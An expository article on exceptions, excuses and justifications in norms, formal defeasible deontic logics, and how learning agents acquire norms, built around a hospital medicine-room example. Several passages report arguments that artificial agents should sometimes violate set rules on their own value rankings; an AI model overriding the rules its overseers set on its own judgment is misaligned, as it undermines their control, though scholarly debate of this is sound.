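# Exceptions and excuses in learned norms: what defeasible logics represent and what trained models pick up

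## What are exceptions and excuses, and how do they differ?

A norm is a rule that a group treats as binding. It obliges, forbids or permits some act under stated or understood conditions. Laws, workplace rules and the custom of joining the back of a queue are all norms. Most norms have exceptions, such as an emergency or a role that carries permission, and people who do break a norm sometimes have an excuse, such as ignorance or coercion. Philosophers and lawyers worked out these distinctions in ordinary language, and logicians then built formal systems for them, called defeasible deontic logics. "Deontic" means concerned with obligation, prohibition and permission, and a "defeasible" rule holds by default, though further facts may cancel it. Engineers have built programs that learn norms from examples of human conduct, rewards and penalties, or text. Whether such a program can learn when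 a rule does not bind depends in part on what kind of thing an exception is.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm, with robots in mind, as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that each other follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another, whereas taking milk in coffee is a widespread preference, since nobody insists on it.

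Norms usually come with sanctions. A sanction is any response that shows disapproval of an act, from a look to a fine. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil distinguish sanctions that compensate from sanctions that deter. A library fine compensates, since it is in effect a charge that makes the late return acceptable to the library. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm because a community could have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce. On their definition, whether a norm binds does not depend on whether anyone is sanctioned for breaking it.

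### Seven ways into the medicine room

A hospital ward has a room full of drugs, with a sign on the door that reads "Do not enter the medicine room." Ordinarily, a visitor reads the sign and walks on. In an ordinary violation, a curious visitor goes in and a nurse tells him off. The norm bound him, he was to blame, and a sanction followed. The table lists seven other entries, in which the answers about obligation, blame and sanction are not all the same.

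| Who goes in | Did the norm bind? | Was anyone to blame? | Did a sanction follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse on duty (role) | No | No | No |
| A visitor whom a nurse invites in (consent) | No | No | No |
| Someone reaching a patient who has collapsed inside (emergency) | No, if emergency is an exception; yes, if it is a justification | No | No |
| A visitor who could not have seen the sign (excuse) | Yes | No | No, once he has explained himself |
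| A thief nobody sees | Yes | Yes | No |
| A porter whom staff see and let pass (tolerated violation) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anyone, after the room has become a linen store (lapse) | No | No | No |

An exception is a condition under which a norm does not bind, so acting against the norm's wording does not violate it. The nurse and the invited visitor both fall under exceptions. Consent creates an exception only when it comes from someone with the standing to give it. An invitation from another visitor would not count. If the hospital had forbidden nurses to bring guests, the norm would still bind the invited visitor, but he would have an excuse because he trusted the nurse, and she would be to blame instead.

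The porter's entry is a tolerated violation, one that others notice and could sanction but let pass. It is easy to confuse with the nurse's entry because staff watch both of them go in and say nothing, but staff could object to the porter and may do so tomorrow. Tolerating violations weakens the norm. According to earlier work cited by Bench-Capon and Modgil, a norm lasts only if people punish violations and also punish those who fail to punish them.

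The norm for the linen store has lapsed, which means it no longer binds anyone, whether because of repeal, expiry or disuse. An exception removes one case from a norm that still binds everyone else, whereas a lapse removes all the cases at once. The old sign may still hang on the door, but on the definition that Malle and colleagues give, it doesn't matter once people no longer follow the norm or hold each other to it. These two conditions need not fail together. Malle and colleagues note that when norms change, strong demand for compliance sometimes continues after compliance has begun to fall. During that time, it may be unclear whether a latecomer is breaking a current norm or ignoring a lapsed one.

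### Rules with an "unless"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart named this structure in a 1949 essay, "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights". His example was contract law, in a passage that *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2016) quotes at length. A student learns that a valid contract in English law needs at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance, in some cases a written memorandum, and consideration (roughly, something of value that each side gives in return). But a claim to a contract can fail even when all these conditions hold, so the student must still learn "what can follow on the word 'unless'". Hart took the term "defeasible" from property law, where it describes an interest that ends if certain events happen but otherwise stays intact.

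The hospital's rule has the same form: nobody may enter unless they are a nurse on duty, a nurse has invited them, or some other exception applies. Because the ban is the default, a guard who knows nothing about a stranger can turn him away without first ruling out every exception. The stranger has to show that one applies. The list of exceptions is also open-ended. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that laws often write their exceptions down, but that no legislator can foresee every case.

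Hart then extended the idea to the concept of human action. Suppose we say that Smith hit a woman, and then learn that she stepped in his way while he was hammering in a nail, that she was about to hit him with a hammer, that a bully forced him, or that he is mad. We would no longer say flatly "he did it", although nobody disputes that the blow landed. Hart inferred that "he did it" primarily ascribes responsibility rather than describing an event, and that this ascription is defeasible in the way a contract is.

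The philosopher Peter Geach objected that the same words can appear in an "if" clause, where they ascribe nothing to anyone. "If Smith hit her, she will have a bruise" accuses no one, but "Smith hit her" must mean the same there as it does alone. Otherwise, we could not combine the two sentences to conclude that she will have a bruise. Hart later accepted the criticism and disowned the whole essay. Duarte d'Almeida thinks this was the wrong reason to disown it, because Geach's objection applies to a theory of what words mean and does not refute Hart's particular claim. He also reports a simpler objection that many critics made, which is that Hart chose an act that looks wrongful from the start, while for most acts, saying that someone did them accuses that person of nothing.

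None of this affected Hart's use of "unless". Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, calls the essay perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility, and finds that its critics uniformly regarded this as the most agreeable part of it. But the essay does not distinguish between the kinds of condition that can follow "unless". Hart's list for Smith groups self-defence with accident, coercion and madness. All of them lead us to withdraw the charge, but a man who hits in self-defence was entitled to do so, while in the other cases he did something bad for which we do not hold him fully responsible.

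### Justification and excuse

*A Plea for Excuses* (Austin, 1956) distinguishes justifications from excuses by looking at what people actually say when someone accuses them. People who justify an act accept responsibility for it but deny that it was bad, while people who excuse it admit that it was bad but deny full responsibility, or any. For example, someone who drops a tea-tray offers a justification if she says the crash averted an emotional storm, and an excuse if she says there was a wasp.

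The same distinction applies to blame. When I blame you for breaking a vase, I may take for granted that you broke it and mainly disapprove of the act, in which case you can answer with a justification. Or I may take for granted that the breakage was bad and mainly hold you responsible for it, in which case you can answer with an excuse. The visitor who could not have seen the sign because a trolley stood in front of it needs an excuse, since he does not claim that it was fine for him to be among the drugs.

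His excuse is unusually good. Austin wrote that "few excuses get us out of it completely", and that the average one still leaves us with a lesser fault. Clumsiness may be my best defence for breaking your dish, but it is still a fault. Excuses are also less acceptable when the stakes are higher. We may plead that we trod on a snail inadvertently, but the same plea fails for a baby, even if it is true, because we expect people to look where they put their feet. Similarly, "I didn't notice the sign" would excuse entering a broom cupboard but would be a weaker excuse for entering a room full of drugs. Sidney Sussex College's account of the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's work describes a similar view, in which an excuse shows that a person acted wrongly but with adequate moral intentions. This reduces the blame without removing it and changes what others think the person owes to make up for the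 wrong. So the "no" in the table's blame column applies to a visitor who could not have seen the sign. If he could have seen it by looking up, the entry would be "less".

Courts have trouble with such degrees because they must find a defendant guilty or not guilty. Austin quotes a case from 1874 in which an asylum attendant, distracted by a colleague's question, turned the wrong tap and scalded a patient to death. Nobody disputed that he had done it or that it was terrible. The argument was over how bad the mistake was, and the judge told the court that manslaughter required gross negligence, which the attendant's own statement did not show. He might still have been at fault to a lesser degree, but a verdict on the manslaughter charge could not reflect that.

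### Emergency as exception or as justification

Austin uses "justification" broadly, for both the plea that an act was permissible in general and the plea that it was right on this one occasion. The nurse makes the first plea, because no rule prohibited what she did. People make the second when they break a rule that does bind them, for a reason good enough to make the breach the right thing to do. The word "justification" is best kept for this second plea. The person who runs in to reach the collapsed patient could make either plea.

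In a passage that Bench-Capon and Modgil quote, Thomas Aquinas holds that a person in manifest and urgent need, with no other remedy, may lawfully take what belongs to someone else, and that this is not properly speaking theft. On that view, the rule against theft does not apply to the case. Bench-Capon and Modgil instead argue that an agent must sometimes be able to violate a norm for the sake of the values behind it. In their version of Hart's example of a park closed to vehicles, bollards meant to protect park users keep out an ambulance, and a man who has had a heart attack in the park dies. They count any departure from the main rule as a violation, which is convenient for designing an agent but leaves aside whether an exception might cover the case. The law has often accepted neither defence, and they note that Victorian England transported people for stealing food.

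The choice affects what the rescuer owes afterwards. The reasoning comes from Gardner's (2008) discussion, in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, of whether it could ever be right to punish an innocent person. Hart had complained that if rules serve only to produce good results, breaking one for a better result leaves nothing to regret, just as we don't regret exchanging a little yoghurt for more of the same yoghurt. Gardner answers with an idea he finds in John Rawls, that a rule is itself a reason for acting, in addition to the reasons for having it. Someone who breaks the rule, even rightly, has failed to act on a reason, and regret makes sense for that alone.

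Whether emergency is a justification or an exception affects apology as well as regret. Suppose the rescuer smashed the lock to get in. If emergency is a justification, she broke a rule that the hospital was entitled to have followed, and she would naturally report it and say she was sorry she had to do it. If emergency is an exception, she has no more to apologise for in going in than the nurse with the key. Even then, she may have to pay for the lock under a separate rule about damaging other people's property, so owing that money doesn't show which reading is right. Logicians use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that arises only when another duty has been violated, and anyone who formalises the hospital's rule has to decide whether the rescuer incurs one.

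There seems to be no general answer to whether entering a restricted hospital area in an emergency is an exception to the rule or a justified violation of it. The hospital can make it an exception by printing "except in an emergency" on the sign. Without those words, the entry looks more like a justified violation if staff would expect the person to tell them about it afterwards, which they would not expect of a nurse.

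### What an observer can see

A person can escape a sanction and still be to blame. Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* contrasts justifications and excuses, which clear a person of blame, with diplomatic immunity, which spares the diplomat the penalty but leaves them just as guilty. A sanction also doesn't prove that there was a violation. Gardner lists several ways punishment can go wrong. Authorities have punished people for wrongs that never happened, people for wrongs someone else committed, and wrongdoers they knew had an excuse.

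Suppose an observer at the door of the medicine room sees every entry, including the thief's, and every reaction, but cannot ask anyone anything. If the visitor who missed the sign explains himself before anyone frowns, the observer records in all seven cases that a person went in and no sanction followed. The first column of the table depends on what the staff hold each other to, and the second on what the person knew and could have done. The observer cannot see either directly. Clues such as a uniform or a patient on the floor help only if the observer already knows that uniforms bear on the rule and shoe colour does not. Malle and colleagues think observation is not enough even to estimate something simpler, the share of people who comply with a norm. They would have the designer give a robot a starting estimate, which it then corrects by watching and questioning people.

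A written rule base avoids this difficulty because a person fills in the first column, typing in the ban and each "unless". Anyone can then read a line, dispute it or delete it. A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A procedure adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the program's outputs fit the cases in the training data. No part of the model has to correspond to the word "unless", and most of the cases at this door are visitors walking past. Bench-Capon and Modgil set machine learning aside because a norm that a program extracts from case records draws its authority from the number of cases that support it. In their view, the method therefore suits rules but not exceptions, since a single precedent can establish an exception in law. Their argument rests on how such methods count cases, and it needs testing against what trained models do.

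## How does a defeasible deontic logic handle a rule and its exceptions?

Suppose a sign on a medicine-room door says "nobody may enter", but nurses are allowed in. Classical logic has no good way to represent this exception because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when we add more. From "nobody may enter", we can conclude that Ada may not enter, and learning that she is a nurse cannot remove that conclusion. If we also add the premise that nurses may enter, we can prove both that she may enter and that she may not, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

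*Enriching deontic logic with typicality* (Chingoma, 2020) gives an example about taxes. Students must not pay tax, but students who work part-time must. John is a student with a part-time job, so he pays. A deontic logic that doesn't allow exceptions treats his payment as a violation of the first rule, although the exception for working students requires it.

We could write the exceptions into the rule, so that it bans anyone who is not a nurse, has no invitation from a nurse and is not responding to an emergency. This version is consistent, but it gives up the default, so a guard would have to rule out every exception before turning a stranger away. We would also have to rewrite the rule for each new exception.

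### Facts, rules and rankings

Defeasible deontic logic keeps the short rule but can withdraw its conclusion when further facts are added. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, define a version in which a theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation. The facts describe the case, such as that this person is a nurse or that there is an emergency. The superiority relation lists which rule wins when two conflict, so "r2 > r1" means that r2 beats r1.

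A defeasible deontic logic has three kinds of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions, such as the rule that a ward sister is a nurse. A defeasible rule gives a conclusion that normally follows but that contrary evidence can defeat. A defeater can block a conclusion but can never establish one. For example, Governatori and colleagues describe a defeater for premium customers who place special orders. It blocks their duty to pay within seven days, but it doesn't forbid them to pay that early.

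*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) attaches such a logic to programs that learn from rewards. It also separates rules about what people ought to do from rules about what counts as what, such as "Opening file X counts as violating a patient's privacy." Without that rule, a ban on violating privacy would not cover opening file X.

The hospital's rules for the medicine room might look like this. An arrow marked O introduces an obligation, one marked P introduces a permission, and ¬ means "not".

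| Rule | In words | In symbols | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Nobody may enter | ⇒O ¬enter | – |
| r2 | A nurse on duty may enter | nurse ⇒P enter | r1 |
| r3 | Anyone may enter in an emergency | emergency ⇒P enter | r1 |
| r4 | Anyone who enters despite a ban must report it | O¬enter, enter ⇒O report | – |
| r5 | An infectious nurse may not enter | nurse, infectious ⇒O ¬enter | r2 |

### From the rules to a verdict

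A rule applies when the facts include everything in its "if" part. If that part mentions an obligation, as in r4, we must already have proved it. A missing fact stops a rule from applying, so a guard who has heard of no emergency can ignore r3.

Governatori and colleagues write +∂O q for "q is defeasibly obligatory". This holds if the facts already include an obligation to do q. Otherwise, it holds when three conditions are met:

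1. The facts do not include an obligation or a permission to do the opposite of q, or a statement that q is not obligatory.
2. At least one obligation rule for q applies.
3. Every rule for the opposite of q either fails to apply or loses to a stronger rule for q that does apply. If the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater, the stronger rule must be an obligation rule.

Neufeld describes reasoning in defeasible deontic logic as an argument in three phases. We give an argument for the conclusion, consider every counter-argument, and rebut each one by showing that it doesn't apply or that a stronger argument defeats it. If we can't rebut them all, the conclusion fails.

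The test for an explicit permission, +∂P q, is similar. Some permission rule for q must apply, and every applicable obligation rule against q must lose to a stronger rule for q. Two permissions never conflict, so a nurse can be permitted both to enter and to stay out. But Governatori and colleagues prove that she is never obliged to do both, as long as the facts are consistent and the ranking of rules contains no cycles.

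Rule r1 applies to everyone, including an ordinary visitor. Rules r2 and r3 oppose its ban on entry, but neither applies to him because he is not a nurse and there is no emergency, so we can prove that he must stay out. If we add the fact that he is a nurse, r2 applies, and no applicable rule for the ban beats it. We can no longer prove the ban, and because r2 beats r1, we can prove an explicit permission. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion, which classical logic does not allow. If we then add that he is infectious, r5 applies and beats r2, so we can prove the ban again.

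| Facts about the person | Can we prove a ban? | Can we prove a permission? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Nurse | No | Yes |
| Nurse, infectious | Yes | No |
| Infectious visitor, emergency | No | Yes |
| Nurse, infectious, emergency | No | No |

In the last row, an infectious nurse wants to go in because a patient has collapsed inside. Rules r1 and r5 support the ban, and two permissions oppose it. r5 overrides the nurse's permission, r2. But the emergency permission, r3, overrides r1 and is not ranked against r5, so the ban cannot be proved. Rules r2 and r3 support letting her enter. Both override r1, but neither overrides r5, so the permission cannot be proved either.

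Logicians call this approach sceptical, because when two applicable rules conflict and nothing ranks them, neither conclusion follows. The hospital can settle the conflict by adding one line that ranks the rules. The nurse may go in if r3 > r5, but not if r5 > r3. An infectious visitor may also enter in the same emergency, because r5 mentions only nurses. The hospital probably didn't intend this, but anyone who reads the rules can find the gap and close it.

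### Permission as an exception

The logic gives no verdict on the infectious nurse, but a door lock still has to open or stay shut. Whether it opens depends on which kind of permission it requires. Someone has a weak permission to do something if we cannot prove that it is forbidden, and a strong permission only if a rule explicitly grants it. The nurse has a weak permission both to enter and to stay out, but no strong permission to enter. A lock that opens unless entry is provably forbidden will therefore let her in, while one that requires explicit permission will not.

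Governatori and colleagues argue that we need both notions, because some permissions exist only to make an exception to a ban. Their example is a rule against U-turns at traffic lights, which does not apply where a sign reads "U-turn permitted". Suppose we write the exception as an obligation to make a U-turn where there is a sign. If this obligation overrides the ban, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn. If neither rule outranks the other, drivers get only a weak permission, which comes from the unresolved conflict between the rules. The sign should instead remove the ban without creating a duty to turn.

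A defeater or a permission rule can do this. Governatori and colleagues find little difference between them, except that a permission rule can hold a ranked list of permissions. But if we wrote r2 and r3 as defeaters and looked only at which obligations follow, we could not distinguish a healthy nurse on an ordinary shift from an infectious nurse in an emergency, since we cannot prove a ban for either. It is worth deriving explicit permissions as well, because the hospital has expressly allowed the first case and has not decided the second.

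### When someone breaks a rule

In this logic, an obligation to stay out does not imply that anyone stays out. If we can prove that the visitor must not enter, and the facts include his entry, the result is a violation rather than a contradiction. The ban still holds after he breaks it, so r4 applies, because its "if" part requires both the ban and the entry. The resulting duty to report his entry is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

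When a nurse enters, we cannot prove that she is banned, so r4 does not apply. If the logic treated her entry as a violation, she would have to report herself every time she entered. The visitor's entry must count as a violation, because an exception would lift the ban for him and the hospital could not ask him for a report. The logic reaches no verdict on the infectious nurse in the emergency. She does not have to report herself either, because r4 requires a ban that we can prove.

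Writing r3 as a permission means treating an emergency as an exception. To treat it as a justification, we could replace r3 with a rule that one must help in an emergency. The duty to help and the duty to stay out would then both hold, and the rescuer could not satisfy both. Neufeld uses the term "normative deadlock" for a situation where every available action violates a norm. The rescuer would be right to go in if helping matters more, but r4 would require her to report the entry afterwards.

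The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations in 1963. It has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic, the simplest formal system of obligation, cannot preserve both features. By its axiom O(p → q) → (O p → O q), the first two sentences give Jones an obligation to tell his neighbours. The third and fourth give him an obligation not to tell them. Another axiom, O p → ¬O¬p, rules out contrary obligations, so the story is contradictory. Rewriting the second sentence as "if he goes, then he ought to tell them" avoids the contradiction, but the new sentence follows from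 the fact that Jones stays at home, because a conditional in classical logic is true whenever its "if" part is false.

In a defeasible deontic logic, we can write the story as one fact, ¬go, and three rules:

- c1: ⇒O go
- c2: go ⇒O tell
- c3: O go, ¬go ⇒O ¬tell

The first rule gives Jones an obligation to go, which he violates. Because he does not go, the third rule (c3) applies and the second (c2) does not, so he must not tell them he is coming, and no contradiction arises. However, c2 gives Jones no reason to tell them he is coming while he is still deciding whether to go. Changing the condition of c2 to "Jones ought to go" gives him that reason, but then c2 and c3 conflict once he stays at home, and someone has to rank c3 above c2.

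Some duties that arise from a violation make up for it, and others do not. Governatori and colleagues use the symbol ⊗, read as "or, failing that", to write a duty and its remedies as a single rule. In their example, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or, failing that, with 5% interest, or, failing that, with 10% interest. A customer who pays the 10% has complied with this rule, though less well than one who paid on time. If we wrote three separate rules, the same customer would have violated two of them. The single rule suits sanctions that compensate, such as a library fine. It doesn't suit what Neufeld calls sub-ideal cases, such as the puzzle in which you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently, because murdering gently does not make up for the murder.

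Governatori and colleagues also apply ⊗ to an Australian law that forbids anyone to engage in credit activities without a licence, with a civil penalty of 2,000 units. They represent the penalty as the remedy and the licence as a permission that overrides the ban. On this reading, an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied to a lower degree. That seems too generous, since the same section also allows up to two years in prison.

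How an institution should respond depends on the kind of case. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare two driverless taxis that break the same speed limit, one to arrive sooner and the other because its passenger has a medical emergency. They would sanction the first and waive the sanction for the second. They call the second case a norm exception, but they define that as an intentional violation for which the agent can give good reasons, so it is a justification in the sense used here. A different kind of logic is needed for someone who violates a rule through no fault of their own, like the visitor who could not have seen the sign, because the proof conditions above only show that he broke r1.

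### What is usual and what is required

Chingoma treats exceptions as cases that are not typical, so the tax law means that a typical student should not pay, and a student with a part-time job is not typical. But "typical" can also mean "common". If most students took part-time jobs, a student with a job would be typical in that sense, but the law would be the same. Similarly, a nurse who comes to the medicine room at three in the morning may be unusual without breaking any rule, while a porter who slips in every day breaks the rule each time, even though his visits are usual.

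*Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (Casini, Meyer and colleagues, July 2026) separates "usually" from "ought" in description logics, which are languages for reasoning about classes of things and how they overlap. Casini and colleagues rank individuals twice, by how well they fit our expectations and by how well they conform to the norms. "Cs are usually Ds" is true when all the most expected Cs are Ds, and "Cs ought to be Ds" is true when all the best-conforming Cs are Ds.

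They then combine the rankings to define a presumptive obligation. "Presumably, Cs ought to be Ds" is true when, among the most expected Cs, those that best conform to the norms are all Ds. In symbols, this is min_N(min_E(C)) ⊆ D, where E is the ranking by expectation and N is the ranking by norms. In their example, PhD students usually don't work, workers should pay tax, and people who don't work should not pay tax, so PhD students presumably should not pay tax. The norms alone would not give this result, because they do not mention PhD students. If we learn that a particular student works, the conclusion changes to "presumably, she should pay", although no norm has changed.

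In this system, users don't have to specify a superiority relation, because a procedure works out which rules are exceptions to which. Given the rules that birds fly, penguins don't, and penguins with jetpacks do, it puts them at levels 0, 1 and 2. It also treats nothing as exceptional unless a rule makes it so. For example, one norm forbids PhD students to study part-time unless they work. Having a family doesn't exempt a PhD student from the ban, because no rule mentions families.

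The automatic ranking can give results that the hospital might not want. When it is applied to r1, r2, r3 and r5, the infectious nurse is banned from entering in an emergency, a case the hand-ranked rules left undecided. This happens because a ban on infectious nurses has to hold for all the best-conforming infectious nurses, including those in emergencies, while a permission to enter in an emergency needs only one best-conforming person who enters, and that person can be healthy.

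Suppose the hospital also requires everyone to wash their hands. Because nurses are an exception to the entry ban, the procedure sets aside all the norms at the lowest level when it reasons about nurses, so we can no longer prove that they must wash their hands. In the version where we rank the rules by hand, r2 overrides only r1, so the hand-washing rule still applies to nurses. Casini and colleagues acknowledge that the method they build on has well-known limits on what it can infer, and say that extensions can overcome them.

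### When people change their minds

Rankings and levels work best for a fixed set of rules, but people often add exceptions later. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, consider a sister who said weeks ago, "Do not help me cook", and now says, "Help me cook these vegetables." Their calculus records what she said and when, then infers what she currently wants.

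The inferences follow a principle called inheritance. An obligation carries over to more general acts, so if you must help cook, you must cook. A prohibition carries over to more specific acts, so if you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables. A later statement can block these inferences. If a speaker says that you cannot cook on Monday, and then that helping to cook in the morning is optional, the second statement makes an exception for helping on Monday morning, but the ban on other cooking remains. If the speaker makes the statements in the opposite order, the ban cancels the permission.

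Designers of multi-agent systems often use another principle, that the more specific norm wins. Olson and colleagues call this a red herring. For example, you can obey both "you must cook" and "you cannot cook vegetables" by cooking something else, so the two norms don't conflict, even though the second may seem to win by being more specific. They prove similar results for the other combinations in which the specific norm wins regardless of order. When norms do conflict, the later one wins.

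Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on accepting inheritance. In standard deontic logic, inheritance has the known problem of implying that someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. Letting the later statement override the earlier one also suits some settings better than others. It seems right for a sister who has changed her mind. But suppose a hospital has told nurses that they may enter, and a manager later puts up a sign that reads "No entry". On this calculus, the sign cancels the nurses' permission. Most nurses would assume that the sign was meant for visitors, and they would be relying on the principle that Olson and colleagues reject.

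### How long a verdict takes

Neufeld cites a proof that the time needed to compute every conclusion of a defeasible deontic theory grows in proportion to the theory's size, measured as the number of rules plus the number of distinct basic statements. Governatori and colleagues report the same linear complexity for their version with permissions. SPINdle, a program that derives conclusions from such theories, can process thousands of rules in under three seconds.

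The logic of Casini and colleagues needs much more computation. Deciding whether a conclusion follows is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The classical description logic it extends is already in the same complexity class, and adding exceptions, obligations and expectations does not move it to a harder one. Olson and colleagues give proofs that their calculus resolves conflicts correctly, but they were still implementing it when they published.

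### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

All of these systems need someone to state the exception. Suppose a toddler wanders into the medicine room and her father runs in after her. If the hospital's list of emergencies does not include lost toddlers, r1 applies, no rule opposes it, and we can prove that he must stay out, just as we can for a thief. In the infectious nurse's case, the logic gave no verdict, so the hospital could see that something needed attention. A missing exception produces an ordinary ban, so the hospital cannot find the mistake by checking its rules for conflicts.

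Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) argue in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* that fixed restrictions are unsuitable for agents in the real world. If designers simply remove the forbidden actions, an agent may cope in a limited and predictable environment, but it cannot adapt when something unforeseen happens. Slavkovik and colleagues similarly say that designers can describe exhaustively what is desirable only in small controlled environments.

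One response is that a defeasible theory can be useful without being complete. The hospital can add a rule that a child alone among drugs counts as an emergency, and leave its other rules unchanged. This is an advantage over rewriting one long rule, but the addition only helps fathers in future cases and comes too late for this one.

Bench-Capon and Modgil propose that agents should instead reason from the values that a norm serves. The agent starts with a diagram of the situations it could be in and the actions that lead from one to another. Each step is labelled with the values it promotes or demotes, such as life, pleasure or justice, and these labels supply arguments for and against each action. The agent also ranks the values. An argument defeats another that it attacks only if its value ranks at least as high. For the father, "go in to protect the child's life" and "stay out to keep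 the drugs secure" attack each other. If life ranks above security, only the first argument's attack succeeds, so he should go in.

Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant works all summer, while the grasshopper plays and then asks for food in winter. A society that wants everyone to work could forbid play. It could also forbid giving food to those who played, which requires ranking justice above the grasshopper's life. In the parable of the prodigal son, a father helps a son who has wasted his inheritance, and Bench-Capon and Modgil explain this by adding mercy as a value and ranking it above justice. To keep people from taking advantage, they then suggest a norm that allows giving food only once. This exception for the first request comes from thinking about what the norm is for, so nobody needed to list it beforehand.

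This is a good answer to the claim that an agent without a complete list has no basis for deciding what to do. But it gives the agent a reason to violate the norm while leaving the norm in force. The father would still be breaking r1 and would still owe a report.

It also has its own difficulties. When an action affects several values, Bench-Capon and Modgil compare only the most important ones, and they leave how much an action promotes a value to further work. If health ranks above security, a visitor who wants a plaster for a paper cut therefore has as strong an argument for going in as someone whose friend has collapsed. People also rank values differently, as Bench-Capon and Modgil accept, so two guards could reach opposite decisions about the same visitor, which is partly what a rule is meant to prevent.

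Someone still has to build the diagram, and this is the larger difficulty. Even the fable needs five variables to record who is alive, who has food and what season it is, and Bench-Capon and Modgil say that modelling a more complex society in the same detail would take a great deal of work. An agent that ranks life above security will help the toddler only if its diagram shows that a small child alone with open boxes of pills could die. Most adults know this without being told, but neither the hospital's rules nor the ranking of values includes it.

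## What does an agent store when it learns a norm by watching others?

A porter new to the ward may never see the hospital's rules, but he can learn them by noticing who goes into the medicine room, who walks past, and what staff say to each other. Programs can learn norms in similar ways. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) cites a survey that sorts the methods by their evidence: sanctions on the program's own actions, what other agents do and how they are sanctioned for it, or what other agents tell the program. In each case, the form in which the program stores a norm determines whether it can include an exception such as "unless you are a nurse".

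### A probability for each candidate rule

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that start with a list of possible norms and work out which ones their neighbours follow. Their small simulated world is adapted from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples around them, and more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. Everyone therefore does better if somebody cleans the river and nobody picks all the apples. Each agent has a marked territory and an appearance that identifies it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

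Formally, a norm in this system is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. The function could depend on anything in the history, so the definition allows any exception, but the actual list of candidates is much narrower. A prohibition names a kind of action and a result it must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation names a trigger, a result and a deadline, such as when the river becomes more than 30% dirty and a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The program generated 68 candidates by combining such features with different thresholds, of which 31 are prohibitions, 37 are obligations and none are permissions.

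The learner gives each candidate a starting probability of 0.05 and revises it whenever the other agents act. For a set of norms N, Bayes' rule gives

P(N | h, s, a) ∝ π(a | h, s, N) × P(N)

where h is the history so far, s is the current state, a is what the others have just done, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The term π(a | h, s, N) is the probability that they would do this if they all knew N and planned accordingly. An exact calculation would have to compare every subset of the 68 norms, and there are about 3 × 10²⁰ of them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead update each norm ν separately, as if it were the only one:

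P(ν | h, s, a) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) × P(ν)

To estimate π, the learner plans from the other agent's position. It computes Q(s, a), the reward the other agent could expect from action a and what follows, minus the penalty for breaking ν. It assumes that the agent chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q), which makes better actions more likely but still allows worse ones.

Suppose the learner watches the door of the medicine room, and a passer-by would go in with probability 0.1 if there were a ban and 0.4 if there were none. Each person who walks past then multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Starting from a probability of 0.05, the learner needs to see fifteen people walk past to reach 0.95, the level at which the agents in the main experiment begin to comply with a norm. Each person who goes in multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4, which cancels the evidence from three or four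 people who walked past. The learner makes the same update whether the person who goes in is a nurse, a thief or a man who could not see the sign, so it does not distinguish exceptions from violations or excuses.

The agent can store an exception only as part of a narrower candidate rule, such as "anyone not dressed as a nurse must stay out", so nurses who go in do not count against the rule. Some of the 68 candidates work this way. The ban on taking apples from other agents' territory lets owners pick their own, and nearly all the obligations depend on how an agent looks. But the agent can learn the nurse rule only if a designer has already put uniforms on the list of features.

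People who walk past support both the broad ban and the narrow one, and because the learner updates its belief in each separately, accepting the narrow ban doesn't lead it to drop the broad one. If nurses seldom come by, both could pass 0.95, and a learner that then took a job as a nurse would stay out. In the experiments, agents often accepted several norms that similarly overlapped, such as the same rule with different dirt thresholds, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the separate updates were probably the cause.

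There is also no superiority relation, the ranking that determines which rule wins in a defeasible logic. An agent loses 1 point for breaking a prohibition and gains 1 point for fulfilling an obligation, so the two roughly cancel when it has to break a prohibition to fulfill an obligation. A designer could make a rescue worth more points than a ban, but enough apples could match those points, which would not be true of a ranking.

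### What the rule learner got right and wrong

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It picked up most of the five within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps. With five norms in force, the learner had found 83% of them on average by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real.

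Some of the false norms came from regularities that had nothing to do with any rule. For example, learners concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. They had never seen anyone do so, because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty.

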